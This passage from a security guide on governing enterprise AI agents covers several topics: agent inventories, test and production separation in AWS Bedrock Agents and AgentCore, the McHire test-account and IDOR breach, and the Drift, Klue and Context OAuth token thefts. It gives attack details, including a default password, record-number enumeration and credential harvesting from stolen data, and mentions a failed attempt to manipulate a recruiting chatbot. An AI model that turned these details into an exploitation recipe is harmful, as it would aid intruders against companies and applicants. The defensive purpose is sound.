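| Email that could leak data | Agents that email outside addresses or let the model fill in the email's details | Tools |
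| Dormant parts | Published agents unused for 30 days, drafts unchanged for 30 days, unused actions and idle maker connections | Last run, stored credentials |
| Maker credentials | Published agents and MCP tools that use the maker's login | Identity used |
| Hard-coded credentials | Passwords or keys written into the agent itself | Stored credentials |
| MCP tools | Every agent that has one | Tools |
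| Missing instructions | Published agents whose model chooses actions without written guidance | Purpose |
| No active owner | Agents whose owner's account is disabled | Owner |

The search results are more useful together. An agent with no authentication may be a deliberate public help page, but if it also appears in the search for maker credentials, a stranger may be able to use an employee's access. *Copilot Studio AI Agents* explains in its description of the authentication search that such an agent logs in to other systems as its creator.

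The ownership search checks for disabled accounts, so it finds an agent whose owner has left the company but misses one whose owner moved from HR to finance and forgot about it. Finding agents forgotten this way requires asking the listed owners whether they still accept responsibility.

The searches check an agent's settings and, in some cases, its use, but none of them calls the agent. The two searches that cover callers show who may use the agent, but a company still has to list the APIs, webhooks and other agents through which those callers could reach it.

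Anyone who saved these searches in February should check that they still work. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced the AgentsInfo table to replace AIAgentsInfo, which was due to remain accessible only until 1 July. The new table covers agents from Copilot Studio, Foundry, Microsoft 365 Copilot and other vendors, as well as agents found on devices. Microsoft promised to update its own published searches, but customers have to rewrite the copies they saved. If a scheduled search fails after the change, someone may see no alerts and assume there are no problems.

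The new arrangement also costs more, because Microsoft now requires a licence for Agent 365, its service for managing agents, before Defender will discover individual Copilot Studio or Foundry agents. The change took effect on 1 July (Miller, 2026, *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365*). Microsoft did not list Power Platform inventory among the features being moved, so a company without the licence should still be able to export its Copilot Studio agents.

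Even with a licence, coverage depends on setup. Microsoft describes AgentsInfo as an inventory of agents registered with Agent 365. To include agents on other companies' clouds, an administrator has to set up registry sync. If a search returns no Amazon agents, the administrator should first check that the sync is on. Microsoft has begun previewing security assessments for agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini and Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude.

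### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a company has 120 agents in its approved register. Exports from its platforms list all 120, plus 45 that are not in the register. The company then searches 90 days of invocation logs and finds 12 of those 45.

| Group | Agents | First step |
|---|---|---|
| In the register and the exports | 120 | Compare the routes that work with the routes approved |
| Unlisted, with runs in the logs | 12 | Find out who calls each agent and what it can do |
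| Unlisted, with no runs in the logs | 33 | Test whether each agent still answers |

The company should deal with the 12 running agents first. Switching them all off could interrupt real work. Checking the logs to see who calls an agent is often the quickest way to find its owner. If an agent accepts anonymous callers or holds powerful credentials, the company should act without waiting for an owner. It can quarantine the agent, which makes it unavailable but keeps its configuration for review. The other agents can keep running for a short fixed period while somebody takes responsibility for them and puts them through approval. The company should also quarantine any agent that nobody has claimed by the deadline.

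A lack of recorded runs is not enough reason to delete the other 33 as unused. Microsoft warns in its post that a published agent can still answer calls when nobody has been using it, and on some platforms an unpublished one can too. Some of the 33 may also have run without leaving a record, because the last run was 91 days ago, the caller was anonymous, or the request bypassed the gateway that keeps the log.

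The company should therefore try to call each of the 33 agents through every route it can find, first as an ordinary employee and then without logging in. The test message should ask for something harmless, such as a description of the agent's function. A reviewer should read the agent's instructions and tools first, because even a harmless request carries some risk if the agent acts on every message it receives. An agent that answers and has no owner goes into quarantine. So does one that doesn't answer, because the reviewer may have missed a route. Deletion can wait until someone has checked for seasonal uses and withdrawn the agent's credentials.

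The 120 approved agents need checking as well. Suppose 30 of them have a working webhook that their approval does not mention. The company then has at least 30 unmanaged routes to approved agents, and it would not find any of them by comparing agent names.

The subtraction at the start is also less reliable than it looks. The number of unlisted agents is

agents in the exports − agents in both the exports and the register.

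If a company's exports list 165 agents and its register lists 120, the number of unregistered agents is 165 − 120 = 45 only if every registered agent is in the exports. If eight register entries refer to deleted agents, only 112 agents are in both lists, and 165 − 112 = 53 are unregistered. Comparing only the totals would miss eight of them. The company needs to match agents by their identifiers, then find out whether the eight leftover entries are obsolete or belong to a platform that nobody exported.

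Matching can take some work because different systems store the identifiers in different formats. A mismatch could make an agent that runs every day look idle. KQL Search's *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info* contains a search that extracts an identifier from a longer piece of text to link an agent in Defender's inventory to its activity. Once the matching works, the company should also search the logs for agents that are in neither the register nor the exports.

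### How often companies find agents they did not know about

In *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and found that 41% had discovered unknown agents more than once. About half (51%) named internal automation or scripting as a place where unknown agents turned up, and 47% named platforms for building on language models. Forty percent named software with built-in automation, and the same share named workflows created by developers. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's analysts interpreted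 the results.

If both percentages describe the same 418 people, at least half of them reported high visibility and also found unknown agents, since 68 + 82 − 100 = 50. The alliance treats this as a sign of misplaced confidence, which may be right for many companies. But a company that installed a good discovery tool last spring might have found dozens of unknown agents and now be justifiably confident. A company that reported finding none may not have looked.

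The headline on the alliance's press release says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, which goes further than the data. The respondents had found the agents in the past year, so those agents were no longer unknown. The survey also cannot show how many agents each company missed, since one forgotten script and a thousand customer-facing agents would both count as a yes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the 82% as covering any unknown "AI agent or workflow", a broad category.

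The same survey found that 65% of respondents had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, the figure was 47%. Neither figure should be used as an estimate for companies in general, because two surveys from one organisation differ so much. The discovery figure is still decent evidence that unlisted agents are common among the kind of companies that answer such surveys. A company will learn more about its own agents from a reconciliation than from these surveys.

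### How an inventory goes wrong

Inventory entries become outdated when they aren't updated to reflect changes. In Microsoft's identity system, deleting an agent's identity leaves behind any user account created for it. The account can no longer log in, but it does not appear as disabled or deleted, so a reviewer could mistake it for a live agent. Power Platform inventory lists a flow's creator as its owner, even after someone else takes over. A company that relies on this column may write to a former employee and wrongly conclude that the flow has no owner.

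Microsoft's sample search for active agents over the last seven days can also mislead. It selects agents whose status is "Active" and whose inventory record dates from that week, but it doesn't show whether any of them ran.

AgentsInfo keeps several snapshots of each agent over time, so counting its rows counts the same agent repeatedly. Microsoft tells analysts to keep only the latest snapshot of each agent. Merging entries by name, however, can miss agents. If the HR agent's maker copied it to test a new form and kept the name, the two entries look like duplicates, but each agent can run and has its own routes. Only entries with the same platform identifier are safe to merge.

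Agents that come with purchased software, as ServiceNow's Record Management agent did, are also easy to miss. Power Platform inventory excludes agents from outside software companies by design, and a search of the company's source code will not find them either. The purchasing department can ask each vendor which agents its product contains, which are active on delivery and how outside programs can call them. It should ask again after major updates, since a vendor can add an agent to a product the company has already approved.

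Unrecorded routes are the hardest omission to detect. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends reviewing the owner, purpose and permissions of every new agent. That rule would not have caught the HR agent's webhook, because its maker added the route to an existing agent. New triggers, endpoints and connections between agents need the same review.

A company can measure how much its inventory misses by planting test agents. An employee who does not maintain the inventory creates ten harmless agents on different platforms, gives each an extra route, and waits a week. If the inventory then contains nine of the agents but only four of the extra routes, the company's method for finding routes needs more work than its method for finding agents. The employee should delete all ten agents afterwards.

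## Keep test agents and test accounts out of production

A thorough inventory will usually find test agents and test accounts that still work. Launching an agent adds routes to it for users but doesn't normally remove the routes its maker used while building it.

Suppose the maker of the HR agent created an employee called Test User in the HR system, with a manager's rights so that it could approve its own leave. While testing bookings, the maker also turned off the agent's confirmation step. After the launch, Test User can still approve leave, the agent still books days off without asking, and its draft still answers anyone who has the test link.

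A missing confirmation step may be the hardest leftover test setting to notice, because the agent works smoothly without it and nobody complains. Testers also tend to loosen login requirements and let an agent use its maker's credentials. Broad deployment permissions can be left over too. AWS tells customers of its newer agent service to use them only for development and testing and to write narrower ones for production, but someone has to come back and make the change.

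### The draft and the test alias in Amazon Bedrock Agents

Amazon Bedrock Agents, which AWS launched in November 2023, separates test versions of an agent from production versions. Every new agent has an editable working draft and a test alias that points to it. An alias is a name through which programs reach one version of an agent. To put the agent into service, the company creates a second alias. Bedrock then takes a numbered snapshot of the agent, called a version, and points the new alias to it, according to AWS's *Deploy an agent*. Nobody can edit a snapshot, so changing the production agent requires a new version.

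Suppose the HR agent runs on Bedrock, its production alias points to version 3, and the maker starts adding a payroll tool. The maker must "prepare" the draft before any edit takes effect.

| Event | What the production alias runs | What the test alias runs |
|---|---|---|
| The company deploys version 3 | Version 3 | A draft identical to version 3 |
| The maker adds the payroll tool | Version 3 | The draft as last prepared, without the tool |
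| The maker prepares the draft | Version 3 | The draft with the payroll tool |
| The company creates version 4 and moves the alias to it | Version 4 | A draft identical to version 4, until the next edit |

After the third event, employees still get the version that the company reviewed. But the draft with the payroll tool can now be called too, both from the test window in AWS's console and by a program. AWS's *Test and troubleshoot agent behavior* describes how a program calls the draft with InvokeAgent, the same API operation that runs the production version. The program supplies the agent's ID, a session ID, a message and an alias ID, which is TSTALIASID for the draft.

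That ID is the same for every agent, so anyone who knows how to call the production version can also call the draft if their AWS credentials permit it.

A program can also call the draft by accident. If a developer writes a script against the test alias and forgets to change the ID at launch, the script will run whatever draft the maker prepared most recently. The company's version history will then be an inaccurate record of what users are getting.

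An alias labeled "test" can still connect to live systems. If the draft's payroll tool connects to the live payroll system, a call to the test alias can change somebody's pay. The draft and version 3 are also not fully separate if they use a tool that runs the same outside code, because an edit to that code affects both.

Pausing an agent could move the draft into production. An administrator pauses an agent by using UpdateAgentAlias to make its alias reject calls, but the same operation also sets which version the alias points to. According to AWS, if the request omits the version, Bedrock creates a new one and assigns the alias to it. A script that pauses the HR agent without specifying "version 3" could therefore point the production alias to an unfinished draft, which would run once someone lifts the pause. The script should specify the version, and the administrator should check it before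 restarting the agent. Pausing applies to one alias at a time, so the test alias can keep accepting calls while production is paused.

### Does permission for all aliases include the test alias?

A permission rule that covers the HR agent's ID followed by an asterisk appears to cover the agent's test alias too, based on several AWS documents read together. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock* ties the permission to run an agent to its aliases. Each alias has an address that ends with the agent's ID followed by the alias's ID, and AWS's *AgentAlias* lists TSTALIASID as a valid alias ID. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, an asterisk in a permission rule stands for any combination of characters, which would include TSTALIASID. None of these documents makes an exception for the test alias. A company can check this on its own agents by calling the test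 alias with the production program's credentials.

Here is how three permissions compare when written in words:

| Permission | Production version | Draft | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: "may run any agent through any alias" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate: "may run the HR agent through any of its aliases" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow: "may run the HR agent through its production alias" | Yes | No | No |

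A reviewer could easily approve the intermediate permission because it names a single agent. It also covers any alias that someone creates later.

AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock Agents* provides a broad and a narrow sample, and both allow more than a program that only sends messages needs. The broad one lets its holder run, edit, prepare and delete every agent in the account. If the program that books leave had this permission, someone who stole its credentials could add a tool to an agent's draft, prepare the draft and call it. The narrow sample allows calls through one alias, but it also lets its holder edit the agent, because AWS wrote it for someone who troubleshoots and updates agents. The company should copy only the part of the narrow sample that allows calls.

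Naming every alias is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of agents. AWS also lets a rule depend on tags, which are labels that administrators attach to aliases. A rule could allow calls only to aliases tagged "production", which excludes the test alias unless somebody gives it that tag. The company then has to limit who can add tags, and AWS's broad sample includes permission to add them.

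### Agents Classic is closed to new customers, but its agents still run

AWS now calls this product Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Existing agents and all calls to them still work, and AWS has no planned end date. A test alias from 2023 can therefore stay callable for years unless someone deletes the agent or restricts access to it.

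The closure also makes it harder to separate test agents from production. AWS lets an account create agents only if it has used the service in the past 12 months, and there is no exception process. A company that built all its Classic agents in one account can no longer create test agents in a second one. It can use narrow permissions to separate test and production agents within the same account, or move to the successor, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

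AWS's recommended migration tool sets up a new agent in AgentCore and doesn't modify the original. This lets the company go back if the new agent fails, but the old agent and its draft will keep answering calls until someone retires them.

### Versions and endpoints in AgentCore

AgentCore has no editable draft. Every change creates a new version that nobody can alter, and programs reach versions through endpoints, which do the job that aliases do in Agents Classic. One endpoint, called DEFAULT, automatically moves to the newest version. A company can create others that stay where they are until someone moves them. AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* gives this example, in which the company creates an endpoint called PROD:

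| Change | DEFAULT points to | PROD points to |
|---|---|---|
| Create the agent | Version 1 | Does not exist yet |
| Change its communication protocol | Version 2 | Does not exist yet |
| Create PROD | Version 2 | Version 2 |
| Replace the agent's software | Version 3 | Version 2 |
| Move PROD to version 3 | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Change the network settings | Version 4 | Version 3 |

According to AWS's *InvokeAgentRuntime*, an AgentCore call that doesn't name an endpoint goes to DEFAULT. The program then gets the newest version, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. This makes a careless call riskier than in Agents Classic, where every request has to name an alias and a program gets the draft only by requesting it. Microsoft's Foundry has a default similar to AgentCore's.

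Permissions can make this mistake harmless. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a caller needs permission for both the agent's runtime (the hosted agent) and the endpoint. If the company gives its production programs permission for only the runtime and the PROD endpoint, AgentCore should reject a call that doesn't name an endpoint. The reviewer has to read the policies attached to both the agent and the caller, since either can grant access.

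This approach suits callers that sign in with AWS credentials. If the runtime accepts OAuth tokens instead, its policy cannot name individual callers and can only restrict access by conditions such as the request's source network. In that case, separate runtimes for test and production are safer.

Pinning an endpoint to a version may not keep every part of the agent unchanged. AgentCore's closest equivalent to Agents Classic is the "harness", which lets a team set up an agent without writing its control software. Each harness version includes the model, instructions and tools, but the migration guide shows a caller choosing a different model for a single call without creating a new version. A company that approved a version with one model should check whether its callers can substitute another.

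Moving PROD to a new version may also leave some conversations on the old one. A customer complained of this in AWS re:Post's *How to delete old runtime versions in agentcore*. Respondents explained that a session normally continues on the version it started with, and that customers could not delete old versions. They also said there was no way to end a session, but AWS now lists an operation for stopping one. A company that withdraws a faulty version should use that operation on any sessions still running it.

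### The McHire test account

In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into a test account that nobody had used since 2019, and through it reached the records of McDonald's job applicants.

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use McHire, a recruitment site where applicants chat with a bot called Olivia. Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, collects contact details and preferred shifts and gives applicants a personality test. Carroll and Curry became interested after reading complaints on Reddit that the bot was giving nonsensical answers. They describe what they did in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

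The researchers began by applying for a job and trying to manipulate the chatbot, Olivia. This failed, as the bot seemed limited to preset responses. They then found the login page for restaurant owners, which directed McDonald's staff to single sign-on but also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". They entered 123456 as both the username and the password and gained access.

They now had administrator access to a test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox, but they still had not seen any real applicant's data. To learn how the system worked, they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and looked at the request the site used to fetch their application. It contained a number for their chat, roughly 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the API returned another person's details.

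The API did not check whether the account was allowed to see the record it requested. Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Carroll and Curry report that the response included the applicant's name, email address, phone number, home address and the application's history. It also included a token for logging in to the site as that applicant.

The researchers concluded from the chat number that they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million applicants. According to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*, the numbers ran in sequence. The researchers did not download the records to count them.

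Paradox disputes part of this in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025). The company says that the researchers retrieved seven chat records, five of which contained personal information, and that most of the records in the system were not tied to a candidate. If so, fewer than about 32 million records concerned an identifiable applicant, and some people had probably applied more than once. Paradox also objects to the word "applications" because the records were chats.

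The researchers are known to have seen five records, but a thief could have taken at most roughly 64 million. Paradox says, based on its logs, that nobody else used the account. The incident therefore seems to have done little harm, but it could have exposed a very large number of people even if only a fraction of the records identified anyone.

The researchers reported the flaws at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June. The password had stopped working by 7:31 p.m., and Paradox confirmed at 10:18 p.m. the next day that it had resolved the issues. Paradox says the repair took a few hours, and McDonald's said it was finished the same day, according to Communications of the ACM. These accounts are compatible if Paradox fixed the API on the first evening and confirmed the fix a day later.

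Paradox accepted full responsibility and wrote that the account "should have been decommissioned". It had tightened its password rules after creating the account but had never changed the account's password, and its penetration tests (simulated attacks) had missed the API flaw. It revoked the login, fixed the API, and promised to publish a security contact and start a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Carroll and Curry had found no security contact and had to email people at random.

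The company had also announced in February 2019 that it had passed two well-known security audits. When Krebs on Security (2025) asked how it had passed, Paradox said that it had not held contractors to its internal standards at the time. It also said that it had required its partners to use single sign-on with multi-factor authentication since 2020. Yet in 2025 a six-digit password alone still opened the test account. A company that introduces a stricter login rule has to apply it to old accounts too, including unused ones.

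Calling this an AI failure would be a stretch, because the attempt to manipulate Olivia failed and nobody got an agent to do anything. A recruitment site with ordinary web forms would have exposed the same kind of records if it had the same password and API flaw. *Security flaw in McDonald’s AI recruitment system exposes data of millions*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), attributes the exposure to the active test account, its weak password and the lack of multi-factor authentication, in combination with the API flaw. McHire is evidence of what stale test access can expose, but the ServiceNow case is better evidence of what a caller can do by misusing an agent.

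The API flaw was more serious than the test account. According to the researchers, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the API, which would include ordinary restaurant managers. Closing the test account would have kept Carroll and Curry out but left the records open to those managers. If Paradox had fixed only the API, the test account would have exposed little beyond a fictional restaurant. But outsiders needed a login to reach the API, and the test account gave them one.

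### Ways to separate test from production

Paradox had a separate restaurant for its tests but kept it in the same live system as the real applicants. There are several stronger forms of separation. In the table below, a tenant is one customer's own area on a shared platform.

| Method | Main cost | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts or tenants | Setting up and maintaining two environments | Test users and broad test permissions reaching production | A production password that someone copies into the test environment |
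| Separate credentials | More keys and logins to issue, store and change | A stolen test key opening live systems | Flaws in a system that test and production share |
| Synthetic data | Making the records realistic enough to be useful | Tests exposing real people's information | Test tools that act on live systems |
| Automatic expiry | Interrupted tests and requests for renewal | Forgotten agents and accounts | Misuse before the expiry date |
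| Promotion by pipeline | Building the pipeline and protecting its credentials | Manual changes to production | Old drafts and accounts that remain open |

Separate accounts are the strongest choice on AWS because they limit the damage from careless permissions. A developer with permission to run every agent in the test account still cannot call an AgentCore agent in the production account unless its owner grants access on both the runtime and the endpoint. Separate accounts protect much less if the test agent has a login to the live HR system, because a caller can then reach real employees' records through the test agent.

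The work and money a second environment requires depend on the agent. An agent that only searches the leave policy might need a second copy of one document. The full HR agent needs a second HR system, or at least a realistic mock that accepts bookings. Some software vendors charge for an extra tenant. For a low-risk agent, separate credentials and an expiry date may be enough.

Separate credentials take less work, but their owners have to keep them separate. Krebs on Security found that a Paradox developer had once used the same seven-digit password for accounts serving several large companies. Anyone who learned it could have tried it on all of them. Separate credentials would not have prevented the McHire breach, though, because the test account already had its own login and the API still gave it other people's records.

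Synthetic data means invented records, such as an employee named Test User with a made-up salary. A copy of the real employee table with the names removed is riskier, since a job title and a start date can be enough to identify someone. The invented records should include awkward cases, like an employee with two jobs or a surname containing an apostrophe. Otherwise the agent may pass its tests and fail in use. A tester should also check where the agent's messages go, because an agent that handles only invented employees can still send a real email to the payroll department.

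A promotion pipeline is a program that copies an agent from test to production by a fixed procedure, so nobody has to edit the production agent by hand. The team should store settings that differ between the two environments separately from the agent. Otherwise the production agent will lack the confirmation step, just as the test agent does. The pipeline can also require a review before it copies anything.

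### How to set an expiry date

The easiest way to protect against a case like McHire is to make test accounts expire automatically. If Paradox had closed test accounts after 90 days without a login, the McHire account would have expired by the end of March 2020, more than five years before Carroll and Curry tried it.

A rule based on inactivity fails, however, if an intruder logs in regularly or a monitoring program checks every night whether the agent answers, because either one keeps the account active. A fixed expiry date avoids this. The company might give each test agent 30 days from its creation and let a named person renew it for another 30. An agent renewed six times is probably doing real work and should go through approval as a production agent.

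On the expiry date, the company should quarantine the agent, disable any test accounts made for it and revoke its credentials. Deleting only the agent could leave Test User with a manager's rights in the HR system. A calendar reminder isn't enough, because it may go to somebody who has left the company. The platform or a scheduled program should close the access automatically, even if nobody responds to a warning.

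In Agents Classic, the draft of a live agent has to stay available for as long as the agent is in service, because the maker uses it to build the next version. But the company can restrict the test alias to the people who develop the agent. It can also remove tools from the draft when a trial ends, then prepare the draft again so that the removal takes effect.

### Checks that show whether the separation holds

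A diagram is poor evidence that the test and production environments are separate, because it usually omits leftover test agents and accounts. The company should run the following checks at launch and after any major change to the platform. They use harmless requests and made-up records.

1. Use the production program's credentials to call the draft. In Agents Classic this means calling TSTALIASID, and in AgentCore it means sending a request without naming an endpoint. AWS should reject both calls.

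2. Add an unusual word to the draft's greeting and prepare the draft, or create a new version in AgentCore. Then call the agent through every production route in the inventory. If the word appears in a reply, that route is running the unreviewed version.

3. Search the company's source code for TSTALIASID and for AgentCore calls that don't name an endpoint. This can find scripts that run only once a month and would not show up in a short test.

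4. Add an invented employee to the live HR system and ask the test agent about them. If it finds the employee, it can read live data. Then ask it to book a day off for an employee who exists only in the test system, and check that no booking or email appears in production.

5. Compare the production agent's settings with the ones the company approved, particularly confirmation steps, login requirements and tool permissions. A reviewer who compares the production agent with the test agent will find no difference if both have the same loosened setting.

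6. Try a test account's login on every sign-in page, including the small links for the vendor's own staff. McHire sent restaurant owners through single sign-on while a link on the same page accepted 123456.

7. Create two invented applicants or employees, log in as a user who may see only one of them, and change the record number in the request to the other's. The system should refuse. This check would have exposed the API flaw at McHire, and it is worth running with an ordinary user's account as well as a test account.

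8. Create a test agent that expires tomorrow, along with an account and a token. The day after tomorrow, try to use each of them separately. A token that still works means that the expiry process disabled the agent without revoking its access.

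## Review third-party integrations and their tokens

A token that still works after its agent is retired is a bigger problem when an outside vendor holds it. When a company connects an outside AI product to one of its systems, it gives the vendor credentials for that system, which the vendor stores on servers the company cannot inspect.

### How an outside product gets access

Suppose a sales manager wants a vendor's chat agent to answer visitors on the company's website and save their details in Salesforce. The manager clicks "Connect" in the vendor's product, and Salesforce shows a consent page with the scopes the product requests. Depending on the company's settings, the manager can agree alone or has to ask an administrator.

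Once someone agrees, Salesforce issues the vendor an access token and a longer-lasting refresh token. The access token usually expires fairly soon, and the vendor then uses the refresh token to get a new one. The connection can therefore keep working for months without another login. Token lifetimes depend on the platform and its settings, and some refresh tokens stay valid until someone revokes them. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context.ai Incident Means for You* that a product connected to Google stores both tokens on its own servers so that it can act on the user's behalf.

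What a stolen token can reach depends on its scopes and on the account behind it. Let S be the data that the scopes cover and P the data that the account may see. The token reaches

S ∩ P,

that is, the data in both. If an administrator connects the chat agent with their own login, P is nearly everything in the system, and only the scopes limit the vendor. A separate account with few permissions keeps P small even if the vendor insists on broad scopes.

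Uninstalling the product may not revoke its tokens, because the product and the grant (the record of consent) are in different systems.

| Action | What it stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the chat window from the website | Visitors' conversations | All of the vendor's credentials |
| Cancel the subscription | The vendor's service | Any token that nobody has revoked |
| Revoke the grant in the connected system | New access tokens under that grant | An access token that has not yet expired, API keys, and other employees' grants |
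| Replace an API key where it was issued | Every copy of the old key | OAuth grants |

The security company Zscaler stopped using the chat agent Drift in July 2025, for reasons unrelated to security. It planned to retire Drift's token at the end of August, after making sure that nothing still depended on it, but intruders used the token in mid-August, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

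### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, which is now combined with Clari. According to security notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

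Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder then exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce instances, from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in an instance, ran queries to retrieve the records, and then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder's main aim was to collect credentials. The intruder deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

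Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The intruder logged in to its Salesforce instance on 12 August and spent hours on 14 August studying how the support system worked and how many requests the API would accept. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted credentials into those cases, so the theft exposed their credentials whether or not they used Drift themselves. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it saw no suspicious use of any.

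On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. The thefts stopped, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August, and Zscaler received its first alert about a week after the thefts ended.

Salesloft said at first that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised all Drift customers to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. Elastic, a software company that had received no warning, checked its systems and found that its Salesforce data was untouched but Drift Email had exposed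 one employee's account.

Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally by changing its own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key at the service that issued it. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Its first notice had asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce immediately. Mandiant, which investigated, later concluded that the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September. Customers who reconnected promptly may therefore have given new tokens to a system the intruder could still reach, although Mandiant's summary does not mention any theft of those tokens.

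A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By September, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the attacks involved them. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* later described the 700 as compromised, omitting Google's "potentially". The figure is safer to read as a count of organisations at risk, because at least one target, Okta itself, lost nothing.

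### Why limits on the agent would not have helped

Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that the intruder used the Salesforce tokens to reach the data directly. Because this did not require running Drift's agent, a stricter login for the chat window, a list of permitted callers or a confirmation step would not have protected anyone's support cases.

An ordinary marketing tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same data, so Drift is evidence about integrations in general, including those of AI products, and not about how language models behave.

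Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. When the intruder tried a stolen Drift token from an unapproved address, Salesforce refused it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in promoting good security, but Zscaler drew the same conclusion after losing customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases.

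### What the Klue incident adds

In June 2026, an intruder used a similar method to steal tokens from Klue, which Salesforce Ben's *Another OAuth Hack* describes as an AI platform for competitive intelligence. Its Battlecards product gives salespeople short briefings on competitors.

According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, the intruder used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and that morning Klue disabled the affected servers and the GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June. On 16 June, victims began receiving extortion emails with a 48-hour deadline.

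The response was much faster than in the Drift case, but more than a dozen organisations have still confirmed they were affected, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. The security company Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes. A script can copy so much in a few hours that even a good vendor may revoke the tokens too late. The customer has more control over how much each token can reach than over how quickly the vendor revokes it.

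Datadog's logs show that some of the intruder's queries failed because the connected account lacked permission to read the requested table. Others failed for technical reasons, such as the size of the table, so the failed queries do not measure how much data the permissions protected.

The intruder may have used a credential left over from testing. Huntress reported that Klue created the credential for a prototype integration and left it active after abandoning the prototype (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). Klue's first public statement mentioned a "legacy credential", but its later summary does not mention a prototype, so that detail rests on Huntress's account. If Huntress is right, this was the same mistake as the McHire test account, but it happened inside a vendor, where a customer's own expiry rules have no effect.

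While the planted code is running, it can collect replacement tokens as easily as the originals, so a customer should wait to reconnect until the vendor has found and removed the cause.

### Who should be allowed to consent

An employee can create this kind of exposure without the company buying anything. In June 2025 the company Context released an AI office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have allowed this, according to Context's *Security Update* (2026).

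An intruder broke into Context's AWS environment in March 2026 and probably took users' OAuth tokens there. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, and after that their Vercel account. This gave the attacker access to internal systems, where they decrypted some customers' environment variables, settings where developers often store keys and passwords. The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive" this way.

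If Vercel had let only administrators consent, an administrator would have had to approve that grant and could easily have refused "Allow All" for an unfamiliar consumer product. The same rule probably would not have blocked Drift, because companies install website chat agents deliberately and Drift had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire.

Administrator-only consent also has drawbacks. An employee who waits two weeks for approval may instead sign up with a personal account and paste company documents into the product. The vendor then has no token for the company's systems, so a breach at the vendor exposes only the pasted documents. But this use doesn't appear in the company's list of grants, and the company has no token to revoke.

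An administrator's mistake can be worse than a user's because, on some platforms, an administrator can consent for every employee at once, while an ordinary user can consent only for their own account. An administrator with many requests to clear may not read the scopes. Attackers also deceive people by phone. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes a year of campaigns that combined such calls with supplier breaches to abuse trusted OAuth connections.

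A mixed rule is probably best for most companies. Employees can grant access themselves when a product asks only for their name and email address, or when it is on a list of approved products with fixed scopes. An administrator decides on anything that reads files, mail or customer records, and answers within, say, two working days. This rule is based on a handful of incidents and common sense, because nobody involved in those incidents compared companies with different consent policies.

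### Reviewing the grants

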